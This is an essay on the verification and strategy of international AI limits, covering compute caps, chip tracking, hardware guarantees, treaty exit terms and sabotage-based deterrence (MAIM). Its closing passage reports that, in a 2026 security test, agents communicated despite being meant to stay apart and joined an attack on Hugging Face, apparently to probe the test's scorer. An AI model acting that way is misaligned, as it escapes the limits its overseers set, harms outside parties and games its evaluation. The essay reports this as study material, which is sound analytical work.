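The conflict between openness and security is much worse for some technologies than for others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) explains this using two variables by which Vaynman and Volpe classify technologies. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, whereas Jervis used the term for telling offense from defense. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is also widely used, a closer look reveals secrets unrelated to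 the agreement.

| | Military use is easy to recognize | Military use looks like civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections, which reveal little about their other forces |
| **Many uses** | Warships: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: states have reached almost no agreements |

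Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and identified a "dead zone" for arms control, made up of technologies that are widely used in both the armed forces and industry and whose military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones. They expect AI to fall into it. An inspector would have to study an AI system's inner workings to learn whether it had a military purpose, and a state that relied on AI that widely would be unlikely to permit this. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use such technologies instead of whether they possess them, but a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

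This describes trained models well, but the hardware that produces them is easier to observe. As Daley points out, a large training cluster is an industrial installation that uses thousands of advanced chips, needs a lot of power and cooling, and depends on suppliers that few companies can replace. A treaty could also limit all very large training runs, so that inspectors would not have to distinguish military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention an interwar equivalent, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which would have been easier to verify than a ban on tanks but very costly to the economy. A limit on the largest training runs would affect far fewer people, though it would still delay useful products.

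Inspections of the hardware could still reveal too much. The same cluster may train a commercial chatbot and analyze intelligence at different times. Records of how many chips a state has, how it connects them and how often they fail would help a rival estimate how quickly that state could mobilize its computing power in a crisis.

### What a treaty could limit

States could limit the compute used in a training run, the number of chips, what models can do, or how widely developers deploy them.

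| Limit on | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Compare declared runs with evidence from chips, networks and power meters | Better training methods produce more capable models from the same compute |
| Total AI chips | Follow chips from the factory to registered data centers | Smuggling and old, unregistered chips; the limit also restricts harmless uses |
| Capabilities | Test models against agreed thresholds | The tests must work even when the developer wants to deceive the testers |
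| Deployment | Check which models large data centers are running and whether they passed required tests | Stolen or published copies can run elsewhere |

A limit on capabilities addresses the danger most directly but is hard to verify. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that such a limit would need tests no developer could fool, and that a state with more chips could still gain an advantage by running more copies of a permitted model. A limit on total chips is the easiest to check, since good supply-chain records might be enough.

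*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats most of these checks as one technical problem, because inspectors must first establish which models, data and code a data center used. Its proposals cover only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which excludes university laboratories and small companies, but also a criminal who downloads an open-weight model. Baker and colleagues caution that proving a model stayed under a compute limit doesn't show that the limit improved safety.

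### Checking declared sites and finding hidden ones

An inspector must establish that a state's declared computing follows the rules and that the state doesn't have enough undeclared computing to break them. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent verification methods, so that a cheater who defeats one may still be caught by another.

| Method | What it could reveal | State of development |
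|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what the chips computed | Basic versions are common; nobody has secured them against a hostile state |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not match the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work does not account for | Needs suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and methods of analysis |
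| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about | Could start soon; depends on employees' loyalty and safety |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of a project | Could start soon; depends on how well staff lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Hidden sites, secret purchases and private messages | Already available; other countries may not trust the findings |

Under the power-meter method, inspectors would use a site's electricity consumption to estimate how much computing it did, then ask the operator to account for all of that computing. They could rerun small samples of the declared work on a separate, secure cluster to check whether the results matched. An operator who claimed to be serving chatbot users while training a forbidden model would have to invent records consistent with both the electricity consumption and the rerun samples.

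The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, judged in August 2026 that none of the main technical verification methods was mature and that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. In one method, a trusted AI system would inspect a company's secrets, report only whether the company had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory. This resembles the INF sensor, which would have reported only the type of missile. Both sides would have to trust the AI system not to lie or leak secrets. The institute proposes a contest in which teams run real AI hardware under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught.

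Without better technology, states that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centers. A shutdown is fairly easy to verify, since an idle site uses little power, but it stops medical research and ordinary business along with dangerous training.

Satellite images can help find large data centers, though Baker and colleagues count them only as a supplement. They show a building and its cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors would have trouble finding secret data centers and should track the chips instead. The United States does not yet have a full system for tracking chips. The Institute for Progress wants the Commerce Department to keep a registry of AI chips and Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require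 a way to verify where the chips are.

### How long would secret training take?

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and a state hides 10,000 chips at one site, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would reach the cap in 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. If a rival's intelligence agencies have a 20 percent chance of discovering the site each month, they have about an 88 percent chance of finding it before then.

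Suppose researchers find a way to reach the same capability with one-fifth of the compute. The hidden chips would then need only about 58 days to finish the run, and the chance of discovery would fall to about 35 percent. The run would also use 2 × 10^25 operations, so it would no longer exceed the cap. The parties could lower the cap to match, but that would not give the agencies more time to discover the run, and it would bring more ordinary developers under the treaty.

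The hidden site might not look unusual. If each of its 10,000 chips needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site uses 14 megawatts, about one-seventieth of the power of a one-gigawatt data center. Analysts searching satellite images for the largest sites would probably miss it. Records of who bought the chips would be better evidence, unless the state had acquired them before the treaty or made them itself.

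A large declared site could hide even more computing, without anyone having to build a secret data center. If inspectors can account for only 95 percent of the computing at a site with a million chips, the missing 5 percent equals 50,000 chips. Those could reach the original cap in 58 days without better training methods.

Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what a model can do. Daley notes that a reasoning model can gain abilities by using more compute when it answers a question, without a new training run. Daley still thinks large training runs are worth monitoring because they produce evidence before the model is finished, but regards them as a warning sign that will need regular revision.

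### Guarantees built into chips

Onni Aarne and James Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that could enforce an agreement as well as report violations. Each AI chip would have a second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could certify what the chip had done or block forbidden work, such as a training run above the cap on a model that had not passed its safety tests.

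Rivals would have to trust hardware that one of them might have sabotaged. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing all the work through two guarantee processors, one made by each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of sampling at least one altered chip from a cheater who slipped in 1,000. They would almost certainly sample one if the cheater needed 10,000 for a secret training run. In either case, they would still have to recognize the alteration. Sampling protects much less against theft, because a thief might need only one altered chip to extract a valuable model.

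Aarne and Petrie also consider how such chips might keep one state from using AI to dominate the others. States could cap the compute in each training run or the total in their data centers, share access to their best models, or give each other a veto over new training. A cap on each run would slow the leading state but might not preserve the balance of power, because a state with more chips could have more AI systems working on better training methods. A veto would give a weaker state leverage, but it would also let a rival switch off computers that hospitals and banks need. Few governments would accept that unless they greatly feared the alternative.

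A leading state would rather promise only to leave its rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. A state that is falling behind has reason to demand limits on the balance of power while it still has the strength to bargain. If it accepts the narrower promise, it may later face new weapons that the promise does not cover. Aarne and Petrie call both kinds of guarantee speculative. States would also have to register or replace the many existing AI chips that lack such processors.

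### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, called for an option to slow or pause frontier development. The company was concerned that AI systems might soon design their own successors and that people might lose control of them. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify.

Anthropic's conditions for a pause would require well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same rules, and each to confirm that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change which company led.

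Anthropic argued that AI is harder to control than missiles because training runs are easy to hide, the inputs have many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continued while others stopped could take the lead. It cited the INF Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on complex technology, but added that such verification systems took decades to build and that there will not be that much time to build one for AI.

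The INF Treaty's rule was also simpler to verify. Once both sides had destroyed their intermediate-range missiles, finding even one was evidence of a violation. Under a slowdown, chips would remain in use for permitted work, and inspectors would have to distinguish that work from forbidden work. Scientific American called the treaty a loose model and said the proposal was short on specifics. Goldstein adds that a global pause would be impossible without China, which Anthropic's analysis never mentions.

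The proposal still usefully distinguishes between wanting a slowdown and having the means to make one credible. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar request in July 2026, asking the US government to support the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. Neither the proposal nor the request commits anyone to stop now. The Institute for Progress recommends using the new US-China dialogue to prepare ways to verify a future agreement. Neither government would have to decide yet whether it wants one.

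### Three inspections or seven

Even with working verification tools, governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much risk of cheating or spying a government would tolerate, not findings from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

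Science alone could not settle the number of inspections, because a president still had to decide what chance of catching a secret test was high enough. Suppose instruments detect 100 suspicious tremors in a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 3 percent chance of catching the test, and seven have a 7 percent chance. If better instruments rule out 90 of the harmless tremors, the chances rise to 30 and 70 percent.

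Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always describe a way to cheat, such as setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity to muffle the shock. The method was real, but a cheater would have needed suitable rock and a way to dig the cavity unnoticed, and supporters of the ban emphasized these difficulties. Daley expects the same argument over compute, with critics treating every imaginable form of cheating as proof that an agreement cannot work.

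AI makes such an argument harder to settle with more data. Better analysis may help inspectors detect a forbidden training run, but it may also let them infer a company's research schedule from harmless records. A state that fears this will release less data, and its rival, now less certain, will demand more access. Daley therefore wants inspectors to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what they collected and kept. That would reduce leaks but could not end them, because intelligence agencies can combine even a narrow report with satellite pictures and job advertisements.

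Scientists can develop some verification methods before politicians want them. An international group of experts spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI, but in short cycles, because 20 years would be far too long.

Daley also proposes a more modest agreement than Anthropic's. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to stop training. This could appeal to both if they mainly want to avoid surprise. It would appeal much less to a country that was ahead and expected to gain a lasting monopoly, because declaring its runs would give its rival time to respond.

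### The case against an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI arms control would fail and that the attempt would favor China. They first object that a treaty would bind the United States more tightly than China, because American courts and agencies would enforce it against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could quietly exempt its own. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear agreements as precedents. They also argue that China wants limits because it is behind and would catch up while the United States slowed down.

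Dodge and Hochberg doubt that inspectors could correct this imbalance. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI power depends on computing time, model weights, skilled engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these could be inspected or capped under a treaty. They warn that cooperation might even spread the technology. The Atoms for Peace program, which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953, shared nuclear knowledge for civilian use, and some of it ended up in weapons programs.

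Dodge and Hochberg propose an alternative that does not require China's consent. The United States and its allies would develop AI as quickly as possible while denying China advanced chips, the machines that make them, cloud access and expertise. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that these advantages could last five to ten years.

There is a strong argument that an equal cap on training compute would require unequal sacrifices. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. If American companies can train with 10^27 operations and Chinese companies with 10^26, a cap of 10^26 would eliminate the United States' entire advantage without restricting China at first. States could agree on unequal limits, as they did in the Washington naval agreements, which allowed Japan a smaller navy than the United States, but China would be unlikely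 to accept a lower limit permanently.

The objection about counting is weaker, because Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on governments being able to track chips. If officials can track chips closely enough to keep them out of China, they can probably use the same records to support a treaty. If they can't, export controls will leak too. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge leaks, including a case in which Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. The Institute for Progress reports a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used cloud services to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. But the United States can tighten export controls without China's approval, which gives them one clear advantage over a treaty.

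Defenders of arms control can also answer the point about bad faith by noting that verification exists because states may cheat. Coe and Vaynman's model requires no trust between states, but it does require a good enough chance of detecting cheating and a penalty that outweighs the gains. The political conflict that Dodge and Hochberg describe may not be permanent. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to the New Books Network, that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leaders or social unrest, can open the way to agreements between adversaries.

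Denying China chips also would not make the models it still builds safer. An AI system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans even if it were eight months behind the best American one. And if the American advantage will last only five to ten years, the United States may get better terms in an agreement now than after that advantage is gone. The Institute for Progress wants to tighten export controls to extend the American lead while developing the tools for a later agreement, but as in the current talks, each policy could undermine the other.

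### Acting on a violation

Versailles supports Dodge and Hochberg on a different point. Other governments knew about German violations and did not act, so better inspections would not have saved the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published their article, argues that the US government has often made the same mistake, ignoring violations to keep an arms control process going. In Coe and Vaynman's model, detection does not deter violations if the violator keeps the benefits of the deal.

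Responding late would be especially harmful with AI because a developer can quickly copy a trained model's weights to many places, making them harder to destroy than a forbidden missile. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance. The penalties could start with extra inspections and rise to a loss of market access. Small, automatic penalties are easier to impose than one severe punishment, which a government may hesitate to use when the evidence is uncertain. Some strategists would go further and have states sabotage the violator's data centers.

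Hardware that blocks forbidden work could remove some of that hesitation. But whoever controlled the chips could also abuse that control to apply economic or political pressure. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through verification equipment. This would protect a state from a single hostile rival, but it would let a violator's allies delay a response.

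*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that no such hardware exists and that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute. In that case, states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. This is a weak incentive if a secret lead in AI could bring lasting power, since a state that expects to dominate may care little whether others trust it.

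### Leaving the agreement

States are more likely to accept a limit if they know how it will end. Finke examined earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified what success would look like or ended once it was achieved. Most did include terms for a member that wanted to leave early.

A fixed end date for a cap is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is any safer, and developers could stockpile chips for the day the cap expires. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with its verdict. Governments could also lift the cap after a period without serious AI incidents, though someone who wanted to prolong the cap could cause one. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could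 extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

A cap kept unchanged for five years would become less restrictive as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a given amount of compute would achieve 243 times as much after five years, and the 10,000 hidden chips could match the original 10^26 run in a little over a day. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a cap, so the agreement would slow development without stopping it. For a stricter limit, members would have to lower the cap regularly or restrict something other than compute.

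Finke would let a member leave early if extraordinary events threatened its interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a similar clause, which the United States used in 2001. Such clauses can cause disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nonproliferation Treaty, but the United States and some other members still regard North Korea as bound by it.

The notice period for leaving the agreement has to be long enough to warn members that one of them is about to resume the race, but short enough not to hold them back while an outsider catches up. Finke recommends four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips and began to build, members could give notice and be free of the cap by the time it finished. Earlier treaties required anything from three months' notice,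 under New START, to two years, under the Washington Naval Treaty. If companies learn to build such data centers in two months, then by Finke's reasoning the notice period should also fall to two months, which would halve the time members have to prepare for a rival's departure.

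## Could the threat of sabotage keep AI competition stable without a treaty?

Rivals that cannot agree on limits might still restrain each other if each could sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. A state with sole control of such a system might dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of one might endanger them just as much. They argue that rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished, and that a state expecting this would have little reason to begin.

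MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that it will become "the default regime" as states recognize the danger. They also want governments to make MAIM safer by explaining what would provoke them, accepting inspections and not shielding their AI projects too heavily from attack. Even if the forecast is right, the recommendation could be unwise because sabotage might lead to war.

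### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the possible responses from mild to severe. A state would first spy on its rival's project to learn how advanced it was. It could then covertly sabotage the project, move to open cyberattacks if that failed, and after that physically attack data centers. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the other government a chance to back down.

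The threat of sabotage can keep competition stable only if rivals can detect a dangerous project, roughly agree on what makes it dangerous, disable it in time, and keep their response from escalating into war. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives as its main example of a dangerous project an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their own successors.

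David Abecassis doubts that this line would work. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, he writes that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Developers could also approach the line gradually. If AI does slightly more of a laboratory's research every month, a rival has no obvious reason to attack in any particular month.

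Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that a vague line can still deter. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory can hand more of its research to AI without outsiders knowing.

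### When sabotage pays

Let *p* be the chance that a rival's project will succeed if nobody interferes, *L* the loss if it does, *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *C* the expected loss from attempting sabotage, including the risk of war. Sabotage reduces the expected loss from the project by *psL*, so it is worthwhile when *psL* > *C*.

The table applies this to three kinds of sabotage, using invented numbers. It assumes that the attacker loses 200 if war breaks out, and that the risk of war is the only downside of sabotage. The last two columns show how likely the rival's success must be for sabotage to be worth the risk.

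| Action | Chance it stops the project | Chance it starts a war | Threshold if domination costs 100 | Threshold if domination costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 10% | 1% | 20% | 10% |
| Open cyberattack | 30% | 5% | 33% | 17% |
| Missile strike | 80% | 50% | Never pays | 63% |

Covert sabotage usually fails, though it is worth trying even on modest suspicion. A missile strike usually works, but it makes sense only to a government that fears domination about as much as war. The case for MAIM therefore depends heavily on *L*, which Hendrycks and Khoja put very high because they think a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give several reasons to put it lower. The leading state may never get far ahead, its rival may be able to steal the model, and states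 can probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate.

Even when a government would find sabotage worthwhile, threatening it may not deter a rival. Suppose the rival's project costs 5, success is worth 100, and sabotage would stop it 80 percent of the time. The project's expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15, so the rival should go ahead. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 percent of the time to make the expected value negative.

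Three RAND analysts raised this problem within days of the proposal's publication, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). As quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they observed that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try to finish.

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice the damage and go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it might have reached. In tabletop exercises, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. A few games among volunteers prove little about real governments, but the results are consistent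 with Stuxnet's limited effect.

A government could strengthen its threat by promising to destroy more than the AI project. Abecassis points out that this shifts the strategy from deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that it will fail, to deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will suffer even if it succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate. If sabotage can't deny success, MAIM has to rely on punishment, which carries much of the risk of war that MAIM was supposed to avoid.

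Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a state that goes ahead. That state might choose less provocative research methods, or spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on AI. In the example, if protection raised the project's cost from 5 to 25 and sabotage still worked 80 percent of the time, the project would lose 5 on average. But protection would presumably make sabotage less likely to work. If it cut the chance to 70 percent, the project would gain 5 on average and the rival should again go ahead.

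### False alarms and missed warnings

A government has to estimate every term in the inequality, and it can be wrong about each in either direction.

| Estimate | Mistake that leads to a needless attack | Mistake that leads to inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds | Taking chips bought for ordinary cloud services as a sign of a secret project | Missing a new training method that needs few chips |
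| Loss if it succeeds | Believing that AI will defeat a nuclear deterrent when it can't | Expecting to copy or steal the model soon afterwards |
| Chance that sabotage works | Assuming that the developers can't restart their work | Assuming that the project is too well protected |
| Cost of acting | Expecting the rival to absorb the damage quietly | Expecting a war over damage the rival would have tolerated |

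Jason Ross Arnold considers the first estimate MAIM's greatest weakness. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, compute and data centers are easiest to watch but may reveal too little about progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Intelligence agencies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, some of which might deliberately understate their progress.

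Better spying would help, but it has the same drawback as inspections. An agent who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the laboratory's government will probably respond with more secrecy.

False alarms are hard to avoid when threats are rare, as with nuclear early warning. Suppose that five of every 100 large AI projects would give a rival lasting dominance if nobody interfered. Analysts correctly flag 80 percent of these but also flag 10 percent of the harmless ones. They therefore flag four dangerous projects and nine or ten harmless ones, so a flagged project has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. If being dominated counts as a loss of 100, that chance justifies covert sabotage but not an open cyberattack. Now suppose the analysts flag projects more readily, catching 95 percent of the dangerous ones but also flagging 30 percent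 of the harmless ones. A flagged project then has only a 14 percent chance of being dangerous, and even covert sabotage is no longer justified.

Leaders under pressure may not make this calculation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that rivals anxiously watching each other could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that even an unjustified fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

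Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause a war, but blame the race to superintelligence. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that clear warnings, regular talks and inspections would make mistakes less likely. This defends MAIM well as a forecast but less well as a recommendation, because a government that announces a policy of preventive sabotage also has to prepare for it, and its rival may mistake the preparations for an attack.

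### Prevention instead of retaliation

A state with well-protected nuclear missiles can wait, because it deters by threatening to retaliate after an attack. Waiting is riskier under MAIM, where states threaten to act before the danger has fully appeared and may lose their chance if they delay.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear side of this contrast as a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of its prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is what the attacker loses by attacking, whether or not the strike succeeds. Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. With a 90 percent chance of success, the prize has to be worth about 12. With a 10 percent chance, it has to be worth 910, and few prizes could be worth that much.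 In the same paper's model of a race to human-level AI, the losing side has no second strike, so it can't rely on retaliation to keep it safe if it waits. That is a strong assumption, because the loser would still have nuclear weapons unless AI could neutralize them.

Time pressure can make it sensible to act on weak evidence. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a rival's project will give it dominance. If the state counts being dominated as a loss of 100, the open cyberattack in the earlier table has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 2. If the state could wait a year, learn the truth and attack only if the danger was real, the expected value would be 0.4 × (0.3 × 100 − 10) = 8, so it should wait. But if better protection by then would cut an attack's chance of working to 10 percent, waiting has an expected value of 0, and the state does better to attack now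 even though the project is probably harmless.

The rival can make the same calculation. Arnold warns of a spiral much like Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. The superpowers stayed at peace because neither could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is about prevention, but think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force, and note that a saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike or know who attacked it.

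That answers several of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, which concerned retaliation and the difficulty of tracing attacks. But the United States and China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. That possibility might deter China from sabotaging an American project, if it decided that American dominance in AI was the smaller risk.

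### Data centers that must stay vulnerable

MAIM works only if attacking AI projects stays cheaper than defending them, the reverse of what offense-defense theory usually recommends. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also kept states vulnerable on purpose, but to retaliation, whereas MAIM exposes data centers to a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are vulnerable enough now. The largest data centers are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. Protecting all this would take years and slow research.

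Dispersing a project across several sites could greatly weaken the threat of sabotage. If a missile strike has an 80 percent chance of destroying one site, it has only about a 33 percent chance of destroying all of them if there are five. If any one site could finish the work, the strike would not be worthwhile even for a state that was sure the project would succeed and feared domination as much as war. In practice, a project reduced to one site in five would probably run much more slowly, so the strike might still give the attacker more time.

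Partly protecting AI projects from sabotage could be worse than protecting them fully or not at all. *Against racing to AGI*, which prefers deterrence to a race, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. That would rule out the first two rows in the table of thresholds and leave the option most likely to start a war.

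Keeping projects vulnerable also conflicts with other safety measures. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists steps that a supporter of MAIM might favor. One is to build data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Another is to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor a project and disrupt it without missiles. But a laboratory that Chinese or American intelligence can penetrate may also be vulnerable to the thieves whom developers' safety policies are meant to keep out.

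Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also keep up with the other's progress, disperse and defend its data centers, and prepare its society for accidents and attacks involving AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, whatever course the technology takes.

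The choice between these policies depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single advance would give one state control over the others. If so, states have little reason to bomb rival AI projects, and resilience is the better investment. If AI that improves itself could turn a lead of a few months into lasting dominance, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, hardened data centers would mainly protect the leading state.

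The evidence so far is mixed. The Astra models' sudden success on AISI's Zero Energy test suggests that at least one dangerous skill can appear abruptly. But the sudden gain came in only one field and did not give the United States control over anyone. This is roughly the uneven progress that Mazarr describes.

### From mutual threats to American plans

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not seem to have revised their proposal in 2026, but discussion in Washington moved closer to one-sided prevention. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at many kinds of tasks. Stokes also wants the government to be ready to steal the technology if China gets it first.

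The options Stokes raises include military strikes on Chinese data centers. This led the OECD to list the proposal in its database of AI incidents and hazards, under the title *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). Critics called the idea reckless. But an exercise would not involve an actual attack, and it could show officials how little they would know when they had to decide. Stokes acknowledges that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment, and that having it would not automatically make a state dominant.

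The plan leaves out the mutual part of MAIM. If the United States may sabotage a Chinese project that threatens it, by the same reasoning China may sabotage an American one, and American companies are ahead. A government that prepares to attack its rival's data centers while hardening its own is trying to win the race.

In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney described missile strikes on data centers as far outside accepted behavior, but in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The bombing is weak support for MAIM, since Iran was already fighting and was not trying to stop an AI project. Striking a data center inside a nuclear power in peacetime would still be a far greater step.

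### How likely is it, and does it need a treaty?

Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the United States is in the lead. China would have to expect a near-total loss of power if America alone built superintelligence (70 percent). It would then have to sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States would have to back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are personal judgments, and raising or lowering each by ten points changes the result to 39 or 15 percent. Even 39 percent is too low for a government to count on MAIM as its main protection.

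If MAIM did take hold, Delaney thinks it would need verification to survive, because a state that could not check on its rival would be tempted to break out in secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a project it can't see, and it needs inspections to see it.

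Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Outsiders can observe these more easily, and a state that acted this early would have a wide margin for error. But such a line would delay many useful products, and states would need to agree on where to put it. The result would be close to the compute limits that treaty supporters propose, with sabotage as the penalty. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested something similar in 2023, when he called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with members willing to bomb a data center that violated it.

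Hendrycks and Khoja concede much of this. They write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Without those, two governments could start sabotaging each other tomorrow, but each would have to guess what the other was building and how much damage it would tolerate.

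## What does a model built for rival states and weapons leave out?

Treaties and threats of sabotage are both designed for two rival governments that each control what their own side builds. This was largely true of missiles, which governments ordered, owned and aimed. It is less true of frontier AI, because private companies build most of it, mainly for customers who have nothing to do with war, and it can do damage that nobody intended.

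### Harm without an attacker

About 1,200 of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 security test communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

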